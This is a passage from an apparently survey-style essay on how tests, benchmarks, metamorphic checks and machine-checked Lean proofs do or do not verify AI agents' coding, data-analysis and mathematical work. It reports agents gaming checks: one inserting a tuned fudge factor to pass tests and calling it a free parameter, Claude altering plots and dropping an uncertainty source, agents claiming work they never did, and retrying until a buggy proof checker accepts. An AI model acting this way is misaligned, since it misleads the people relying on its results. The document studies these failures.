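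METR's published averages suggest a slightly smaller share. They imply that about 58 per cent of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent of all the patches. Maintainers thus rejected about 60 per cent of the passing patches, or about 42 per cent after the adjustment for human work. That adjustment rests on 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted rejection rate between 28 and 52 per cent. Even a rate of 28 per cent would be a substantial gap between passing the tests and being acceptable.

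Some rejected patches had bugs that the tests had missed or broke other parts of the project, while others were rejected only for poor code quality. The gap also affects estimates of what AI can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but only tasks of about 8 minutes if it meant the maintainers' approval.

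The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. Maintainers may also have recognised fixes that their projects had already adopted. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, so models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. The newest model METR studied dates from September 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be quite different.

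### Turning maintainers' standards into tests

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to make maintainers' standards testable. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers from 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed what they would require before merging a solution to each one. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours, or more than 6,000 hours for the full set.

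Many of the checks are automatic. A program runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't be checking the repair. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model judges readability by comparing the patch with a written criterion. Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. To test the criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

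One task was to add a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way. The maintainers still treated this as a reason to block the change, because if someone later modified the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. A test of the program's current behaviour can't detect this problem, because it would appear only after that later modification.

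When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the newer version also gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the human developer's fix online.

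Some structural checks take much less effort. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, measures whether agents use the functions that the framework already provides. Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the right function without prompting in 41 per cent of 63 runs, compared with previous scores of 8 to 35 per cent. In eight runs it wrote its own replacement, which may work but leaves the project with more code to maintain.

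Regehr doesn't know of a good automatic check for a program's overall architecture. He cites JustHTML, a web-page parser that an agent built against a large existing test suite. The agent produced a poor design, and the project's author had to guide it through a reorganisation. Needless complexity is also hard to detect automatically. When Regehr asked an agent for a small addition to LLVM, the agent included an elaborate mechanism for coordinating parallel work, even though the code never runs in parallel.

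Documentation is similarly hard to test, because a program can easily check that every function has an entry but can't easily check that the explanation is clear. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that documentation and tidy code will matter less once agents do most of the maintenance, since both become more useful as a project grows.

### Edits that the tests don't need

A patch can also contain changes that the task never required, and passing tests don't reveal them. To find such changes, Goel and colleagues undid one block at a time in 7,660 passing patches by 18 models, as they had with the developers' fixes. They counted a block as unneeded if the task's tests still passed without it.

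On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Much of the difference is probably harmless or even useful. Of the edits that the tests didn't require, 61 per cent added or changed tests and 13 per cent were documentation, which METR's reviewers had found lacking in earlier agents' work. In the program code itself, 11 per cent of the blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with 14 per cent in an average developer patch. (Long patches contain more unneeded blocks, which is why the share was a third when the team counted all the developers' blocks together.)

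When Goel and colleagues ran extra inputs through the programs, 89 per cent of the unneeded blocks they checked changed behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error. Some of these changes may be valuable behaviour that the tests fail to cover, and others may be changes that nobody asked for. To separate them, the team used a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' fix. Under this check, the agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than the developers to 4.5 points worse. But the stricter check favours the developers, because any part of their own fix that changes behaviour matches the fix by definition. Neither comparison shows whether agents or developers add more unnecessary code.

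Removing the excess automatically is risky. The team tried deleting every block whose removal caused no failures in the agent's own tests or the project's existing ones. This removed 67 per cent of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11 per cent of the trimmed patches no longer passed the official tests. When the agent reviewed its own patch instead, about two-thirds of the blocks it picked out were unneeded, but it found only 36 per cent of all the unneeded blocks.

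## Data analyses and scientific code with no known answer

Someone who reviews a patch usually knows what the program should do, but someone who asks an agent whether coffee affects health has no expected answer to put in a test. Elaine Weyuker described this problem in 1982 in *On Testing Nontestable Programs*. In a passage that DevelopSense quotes, she wrote that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a program that gives the cosine of 72 as 4.2 must be faulty, because no cosine is greater than 1. An answer of −0.97 passes that check, but it is right only if the 72 is in radians. In degrees, the cosine is about 0.31.

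Unit tests can confirm that a function computes an average correctly, but not that the analysis needed an average or that the right records went into it. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) lists mistakes of this kind that AI reviewers found and human reviewers had missed. In one, the analysts set the number of observations per year to 365 for data recorded on trading days. The code ran without an error, but it treated about 17 months of data as a year because markets open on only about 252 days a year.

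### How often a wrong analysis looks normal

Researchers can count such errors only on questions whose answers they already know. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited a data-analysis agent's work on 1,054 tasks with known answers. In 405 of them, the agent gave a wrong result that looked normal and reported no problem. That was 42 per cent of the tasks on which it gave a substantive result.

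One task was to put two top-five rankings side by side. The agent combined the lists without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. In another task, the agent joined two tables and kept only the years present in both, which dropped one year.

Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that checks each of an agent's steps against a record of what the data contain. For example, RADAR rejects a search for "United States" in a column whose complete list of values is "USA" and "Canada". With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of delivered results, but errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent. A program can more easily detect that a value is missing from a column than that the question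 was about a different column.

These rates come from one underlying model, but other studies report the same pattern. *TxBench-PP* (2026) reviewed 1,834 failed runs on drug-research tasks and found that in most of them the agent had examined the data and followed a plausible analysis. In one run, the agent used the wrong one of the experiment's two sets of protein measurements. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents reusing neuroscience recordings often made different mistakes each time they attempted the same task.

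For open research questions, a reviewer can at least compare the report with the records of the work. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-up papers on problems set by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

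### CLAX-PT and the number 0.27

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a case with much closer supervision. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it wrote CLAX-PT, a module of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The module produces nine power spectra, curves that show how strongly matter or galaxies cluster at different scales.

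The project had a reference implementation, CLASS-PT, an established program that makes the same predictions. The tests compared each function's output with CLASS-PT's, and the target was agreement to within about 1 per cent. Cosmologists run such software for many possible universes, for example with different amounts of matter, to find out which fits the galaxies they observe. The program therefore has to contain the right physics, not just match CLASS-PT for the universe used in testing.

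The comparison worked well for ordinary mistakes. Of the 15 issues Nguyen counts, the agent resolved ten without help, mostly errors in units, conventions and copied formulas. Nguyen sped up the fixes for two more by noticing that some values were the wrong size. The other three required a physicist's judgement.

The first of these took up more than half the project. After 24 sessions, the three simplest spectra passed, but the other six had errors of 8 to 86 per cent. A smoothing effect in those six depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight, but the agent had chosen a design that treated it as the same in every direction. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, and each change that improved one spectrum made another worse. When Nguyen asked whether the design could represent the physics at all, the agent defended the design. Once Nguyen told it that the smoothing depended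 on direction, the agent rebuilt the code in one session, and the errors fell to 1 or 2 per cent.

Throughout those 33 sessions, the tests had correctly reported a failure. They were less useful for the next mistake. Two spectra were still slightly outside the target, and the agent traced the problem to a formula containing the factor

1 + Σ²k²,

where k is the scale and Σ² is the strength of the smoothing. The agent multiplied the second term by a new number, α, and tried values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, all nine spectra came within 1 per cent of the reference, and the agent committed the change with every test passing. Nguyen's written rules banned fudge factors, but the agent had described α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

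Nguyen asked what α stood for in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither. Setting α to zero pushed some errors back above 1 per cent, which Nguyen took as a sign that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. That test alone would have proved little, because removing a genuine term also makes results worse. Asking what α meant was more revealing, because a real physical effect would have had a derivation. The fault was that this part of the code still used smoothing that ignored direction. A three-line correction replaced the fudge factor after 50 minutes, and all nine spectra then passed without any tuned number.

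CLASS-PT exposed most of the errors, but the agent also fitted α to its numbers. Its source code contained the right treatment of the smoothing, in a branch the agent had found in its first sessions and decided not to follow.

Nguyen argues that α = 0.27 would have given wrong predictions for any other universe. The project's tests included other universes, but something else exposed the patch, so it is unclear how large those errors would have been. The study also covers only one project and one supervisor, who classified the issues partly from memory and stepped in only when the agent was stuck. It therefore can't show how often the supervisor's own instincts would have been wrong. Nguyen contrasts CLAX-PT with Carlini's C compiler, whose correctness Nguyen believes tests capture fully. But fuzzers found miscompilations in that compiler, which suggests that the contrast is weaker than Nguyen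 describes.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes a similar experience with a calculation that had no complete reference. He used only text prompts to guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical paper on the shape of the debris from particle collisions. The first full draft looked professional and its plots matched expectations, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. For one uncertainty plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty that it considered too large, then altered the curve to look smoother.

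The paper's central formula was also wrong. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural enough that Schwartz missed the error at first, and he then needed hours to confirm it. The final, correct uncertainty plot looks similar to the faked one, so nobody could have told from the plots alone which was sound.

Eulig (2026) looked for such cases in a controlled setting in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Agents ran a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice and had to find a feature of the light's arrival times that would distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. Three agents measured how much of each flash arrived in roughly the first quarter of its duration. At 10 metres, this was 92 per cent for electrons and 69 per cent for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

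In fact, 37 per cent of a muon's light arrives in the first nanosecond after the first photon, compared with 17 per cent of an electron's. The agents' measure misled them because electrons produce about eight times as many photons at that distance, so their flashes are more likely to include a photon that arrives very late. If 100 photons arrive evenly over 10 nanoseconds, a quarter of them arrive in the first quarter of the flash. If one more photon arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter becomes 25 nanoseconds long and contains 100 of the 101 photons. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference between them disappeared.

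Eulig found results that looked right but rested on faulty reasoning in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two older Gemini models. He presents these cases as proof that the failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

Eulig also proposes a check that doesn't require the right answer. The reviewer works out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it, and tests the prediction there. This check flagged four of the seven cases. He found the other three only by recalculating them with a measure he already knew to be sound, which a researcher on a new problem wouldn't have. He designed both checks after seeing the failures, so they may work less well on new ones. A wrong explanation can also pass if its predictions are correct under the conditions the reviewer tests.

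### Partial checks and an error that survives them

Eulig's check is one of several that test an analysis without a known answer. The most general is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same output for a number and its negative. A tester can apply one such rule to millions of inputs without knowing the right output for any of them. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) credits the idea to T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, who proposed it in 1998.

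Doubling every weight must not change a weighted mean, because the factor of two cancels:

Σ(2w × x) ÷ Σ(2w) = Σ(w × x) ÷ Σw.

Suppose a city wants to know the average daily electricity use of its homes. It surveys three homes, each representing a number of similar ones.

| Surveyed home | Daily use (kWh) | Homes it represents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 300 |
| C (empty) | 0 | 100 |

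The 500 homes use 7,000 kWh in total, so the average is 14. An agent that assumes a zero means a missing reading will drop home C, divide 7,000 by 400 and report 17.5. The table below shows five kinds of check on its program, each with one version that misses the error and one that exposes it.

| Check | A version that misses the error | A version that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic relation | Double every weight: the answer stays at 17.5, as it should | Add 5 to every reading: the answer should rise by 5 but rises by 1.5 |
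| Limiting case, simple enough to solve by hand | Every home uses 12: the program gives 12 | Every home uses 0: the program has no data left |
| Conserved quantity, which processing must not change | Total electricity: 7,000 before and after cleaning | Number of homes: 500 before cleaning, 400 after |
| Planted answer, hidden in simulated data | Simulated homes are all occupied and average 14: the program gives 14 | Some simulated homes are empty: the program's answer is too high |
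| Independent re-analysis | A second agent also treats zeros as missing and gets 17.5 | A second analyst asks the surveyors what a zero means and gets 14 |

A team could run all five checks in the middle column and see nothing wrong. Adding a constant and counting the homes are routine, so they might expose the error even if nobody suspected it. The simulation is less likely to help if the same agent writes it, because an agent that treats zeros as missing readings has no reason to simulate empty homes.

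Scientists already use checks of this kind when they work with agents. In *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (2026), physicists had Claude calculate quantities needed to study a hypothetical form of radioactive decay. Other researchers had already worked out the parts of the calculation that become infinite and have to cancel, and Claude's results for those parts matched theirs on the first attempt. This agreement is good evidence that the method was set up correctly, but it would not reveal an error confined to the finite part of the answer.

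Schwartz asked Claude to run the standard cross-checks in his field, including limits in which a new formula must reduce to a known one, and each check exposed some bugs. Claude could do a check in about five minutes once he named it, but it didn't know which checks to run. He also had GPT and Gemini examine Claude's calculations. Agreement among all three was usually a good sign, but he found a few places where they had all missed the same terms.

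### Many defensible analyses

An analysis can be free of errors and still mislead, because most questions allow more than one reasonable method. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams made different but reasonable choices, such as which other factors to adjust for. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call these branching choices the "garden of forking paths".

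Some choices in an analysis are so small that nobody would think to report them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models given identical instructions and settings produced different results. In one case, the program had to keep the first record of each kind, and the answer depended on how it ordered records with the same date.

An agent can follow many paths and report only one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied this with four questions, one of which was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state:

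1. Every agent received the same data and the same question, with an instruction to analyse them rigorously.
2. Each agent also received a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for welfare. Nobody asked it to reach a particular result.
3. The agent fitted ten statistical models, studied the results and chose ten more, for ten rounds.
4. It then picked one of the 100 models to report.

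On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between them was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on immigration. There was almost no gap after the first round, but it widened as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose which model to report. When the first simple models showed a slight negative effect, one agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while an agent with the opposite belief attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

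An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of the human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. Like a journal's readers, they saw a summary of the reported analysis but not the other 99 models. Each reported model could also pass the checks in the electricity example, because the bias comes from choosing among models, not from a flaw in the chosen model.

A short calculation shows why trying many models is risky. If there is no real effect, and each of k independent analyses has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to find one, the chance that at least one does so is

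1 − 0.95^k.

If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 20 independent analyses have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it still rises with every attempt. Each full run in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Testing agents on data with a known answer can expose this bias if the test covers the choice of model as well as the model itself. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any connection with attitudes to welfare, so the true effect was zero. The agents with opposite beliefs still reported opposite effects, and the gap between them was about 40 per cent as large as it had been with the unshuffled data.

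Other experiments give mixed results on whether a stated belief is enough to bias an agent. In almost 5,000 runs on three data sets, Bertran and colleagues found that a belief made only a modest difference, while instructions to look for supporting evidence had a much larger effect. The share of agents that endorsed the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data, between the most sceptical agents and those told most strongly to find support. Excluding the third of runs that an AI auditor rejected narrowed the difference but did not remove it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that giving agents an anti-immigration belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Miao and colleagues' agents may have been easier to sway because each had 100 results to choose from.

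Miao and colleagues propose reporting an *m-value*, the share of plausible analyses that would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If 20 of 1,000 plausible analyses give a result at least that extreme, the m-value is 0.02. They estimate it by having many agents analyse the question and logging every model the agents try. Of the human analyses in the immigration study, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if teams had reported plausible analyses at random. The measure depends on what the agents consider plausible, so it won't reveal a mistake that nearly all of them make.

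Adding agents doesn't settle which analysis is right. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that more agents did not produce agreement, and that agents shown example papers tended to imitate those papers. The paper describes a system that lists the possible analysis choices and screens them for validity before anyone has seen an estimate, so that a welcome result can't influence which choices count as valid.

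### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

An agent writing a compiler can find many of its own mistakes by running tests, but an agent doing research often has no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify from its performance on open-ended ones.

Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently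 published one that the models had never seen. The agents achieved at most 15 per cent of the published method's gains. Performance on that task was easy to measure, so the hard part was coming up with the idea rather than checking it.

Some recent results suggest that the gap is narrower or less consistent than this. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly did not choose better questions. They also cite an analysis in which AI's skill at directing its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Designing a study is an open-ended task, so these results are hard to reconcile with a general failure at open-ended work.

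Agents can also struggle with tasks that are relatively easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Ordinary tests can catch many faults in such code, whereas monitoring training can require judging what looks abnormal.

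The evidence on both sides comes from a few narrow evaluations, and two rejected papers are too few to establish a trend. It is clearer that the reviewers who rejected those papers had an advantage that someone checking an agent's answer to a new question usually lacks, because they had already studied the same questions for their own research.

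## Machine-checked proofs and the specifications they rest on

Mathematicians also work on questions whose answers nobody knows, but unlike most researchers, they can write a proof in a formal language and have a program called a *proof checker* verify every step. Programmers can use the same tools to prove that a program meets its specification. Most of the proofs described here are in Lean, a language for writing programs, theorems and proofs. A part of Lean called the *kernel* checks whether each proof is valid.

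A proof covers every input that the theorem mentions, so nobody has to choose a sample. Take insertion sort, which puts a list of numbers in order by inserting them one at a time into a new list. The proof that the new list is always in order has two steps:

1. The new list starts empty, and an empty list is in order.
2. If a list is in order, it stays in order when a number goes in just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.

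The function builds every result by repeating the second step, so the argument covers lists of any length. Tests could have tried only some of those lists. The argument closes what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap.

Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, observes that once a theorem's statement is right, its proof in theory only has to exist. A team can rely on the checker to verify a million lines of proof, but someone still has to read the statement to make sure it is right.

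### A sorting function that returns nothing

The statement that the output is always in order leaves out something so obvious that it is easy to forget. This Lean program satisfies it:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

Suppose a function meant to sort a list of numbers ignores its input and returns an empty list. Its specification requires only that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. An empty list meets that requirement, so Lean accepts a proof that the function satisfies its specification. Adding requirements can rule out this function, but other incorrect functions may still meet them.

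| What the theorem requires of the output | A bad function that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| It is in order | Returns an empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | Drops repeats, so 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None, if the items are plain numbers |

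The last version allows only one output for each list of numbers, but it doesn't limit running time. A function that tried every arrangement until it found an ordered one would satisfy it, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. If the items were staff records sorted by department, the theorem also wouldn't determine the order of people within a department.

A theorem can also hold because its conditions never apply, and a checker will still accept it. For example, any function "correctly sorts every list that is both empty and ten items long", because no such list exists.

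### CompCert's unproved parts

Even a well-chosen theorem covers only the code it is about, and it takes for granted whatever that code runs on. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, ran into both limits when they used Csmith to test CompCert, the C compiler with machine-checked optimisations. They found six miscompilations in its front end, which processes the C source code before the optimisations and which at that point nobody had fully verified. One involved this expression:

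`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the answer should be 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. An unsigned comparison would explain this, because −1 would become 4,294,967,295.

Two other bugs came from a gap in the specification. Proving a compiler correct requires a formal description of the processor, and CompCert's description of the PowerPC omitted the requirement that a certain number inside an instruction fit in 16 bits. The compiler produced an instruction with −44,432 in that position, where the lowest possible value is −32,768. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but no real PowerPC has such an instruction. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.

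CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proofs to more of the front end, including C's implicit conversions between number types. Tests with Csmith found no incorrectly compiled programs in the version then under development. Yang and colleagues also found none of the optimiser bugs in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler they tested, which is strong evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a compiler they cover.

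### A compression library built by ten agents

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most projects. Langley cites the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Langley thinks language models could remove most of this work, and used them to build a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean.

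In another project, ten agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, without human help. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of its main theorems, which is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

The blogger then removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the program had been verified, and had the agent attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs, and found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

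One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. The code read the size of the contents from the file and requested that much memory without checking whether it was plausible. A tiny file with a listed content size of several exabytes made the program crash. The blogger had introduced the code under attack as "purely the verified code", but this part had no theorems, which shows how easy it is to overestimate what a proof covers.

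The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program would then read a file into a 23-byte space and overwrite the memory beyond it, a fault that attackers often exploit. Every version of Lean until then had the bug.

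The theorem has gaps too. It doesn't cover data of a gigabyte or more, or compressed files that lean-zip didn't produce, such as those from an attacker. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. And if the agents had misread the zlib format in the same way when writing the compressor and the decompressor, every file would survive the round trip, but no other program could open the compressed version. Tests written by a program's own author have the same weakness. lean-zip has further theorems about parts of the format, which narrow these gaps if they describe the format correctly. An easy way to check would be to see whether lean-zip can open files made by the original zlib.

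### False proofs that Lean accepted

The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Neither Kumar nor anyone else had found a starting number that fails to reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, handled certain complicated data types. According to the Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem three days later, and a fix followed within an hour of the report.

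According to Openwall (2026), a site that publishes security notices, a separately written checker called Nanoda had also accepted the disproof. As with N-version programming, programs written by different people can still share faults.

A second false proof was easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If the requested position was extremely large, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. This mismatch let the security firm prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a proof uses. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, but this one used a fourth because it depended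 on trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The same check showed nothing suspicious in the Collatz disproof, because the fault there was in the kernel.

A person making an honest mistake is unlikely to hit a bug like these, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof is more likely to, for the same reason that an agent found the formula behind the key-value store's test data.

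### Fermat's Last Theorem in one line

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. After two months of checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

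Nobody had to read those lines to know what they prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote everything else. Three checks then connected the proof to the theorem:

1. Lean confirmed that the proof was complete and used only the three standard axioms.
2. A tool called comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics.
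3. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads his own project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator himself. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it "checks out".

The proof defines many advanced objects, and one of those definitions could differ from what mathematicians mean by the term. Such an error could prevent the proof from being completed, but it wouldn't affect the result of a completed proof, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. It would matter to anyone who reused that part of the proof for something else.

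The agents checked one another's intermediate statements, mainly to avoid wasting time on false ones, and caught several. One agent noticed that a statement's conditions might be impossible to meet for some values, in which case it would be true for those values only because it never applied to them.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, at one-seventh of the length. This time the agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas from the first run. Fixing the statements in advance prevents agents from quietly replacing a hard goal with an easier one.

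### A theorem with definitions to check

In October 2026, Axiom Math completed a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem states that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, needed 24 days and 43.1 million lines of Lean. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, the most serious in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, avoided that problem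 by using a different argument.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem because it includes families and exceptions that each need a definition. Lean would expose some wrong definitions but not others. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if the definition of a family were too broad, the theorem would still be true, only weaker. For example, if a "family" included every finite group, the classification could be proved in one line.

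So a person has to compare the definitions with the mathematical literature. Cureton and colleagues make this easier by publishing the plan they gave the agents alongside the Lean code. Writing the definitions is a substantial task even without a proof. Van Doorn did this years earlier in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019). For most of the six sporadic groups known as pariahs, he listed a few generating elements and the equations they satisfy. To skip the supporting proofs, he openly added an axiom that can be used to prove any statement in Lean, even 1 = 2, so readers should always check the list of axioms.

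Another way to test a definition is to prove a known fact about what it defines. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs the groups in eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups, then proves that each group is simple and has the known number of elements. A badly wrong definition would probably not give the right number.

Published definitions can also conflict. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports on a team led from Tsinghua University that is formalising part of the same classification. The team's system resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources, and it stops for human input whenever something is doubtful.

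### Why a payroll system is harder to specify

Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, and the people who wanted a proof wanted exactly that statement proved. Software rarely comes with an agreed, exact statement of what it should do. A formal specification of a payroll system would have to define overtime, sick leave, pension contributions and hundreds of other terms, all of which affect what people are paid.

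Suppose staff earn overtime for any hours beyond 40 in a week, and someone's only shifts this month are nine hours a day from Sunday to Thursday. If the week starts on Sunday, that person worked 45 hours and earned five hours of overtime. If it starts on Monday, the Sunday shift belongs to the previous week, the other four total 36 hours, and there is no overtime. An agent could write a flawless proof for either version. In the classification, leaving out a real group would have made the theorem false, but starting the week on the wrong day makes no theorem false, so the right day can only be determined from the employment contract.

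A browser is harder still. Its specification would have to describe fonts, scripts, network failures and security rules, and users also expect a browser to display pages that break the official standards. The standards change, and each change means revising the specification and perhaps the proof.

Agents can write formal specifications too, but they may get them wrong. In Zhong and colleagues' study, agents often failed to turn a single written requirement into faithful executable checks. The failure rate for formal specifications may differ, but both tasks require the agent to interpret the requirement. That can be difficult even for an expert such as Langley, who had to read one section of the Zstandard standard half a dozen times to get a decent grasp of it.

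### Whether proof can replace review

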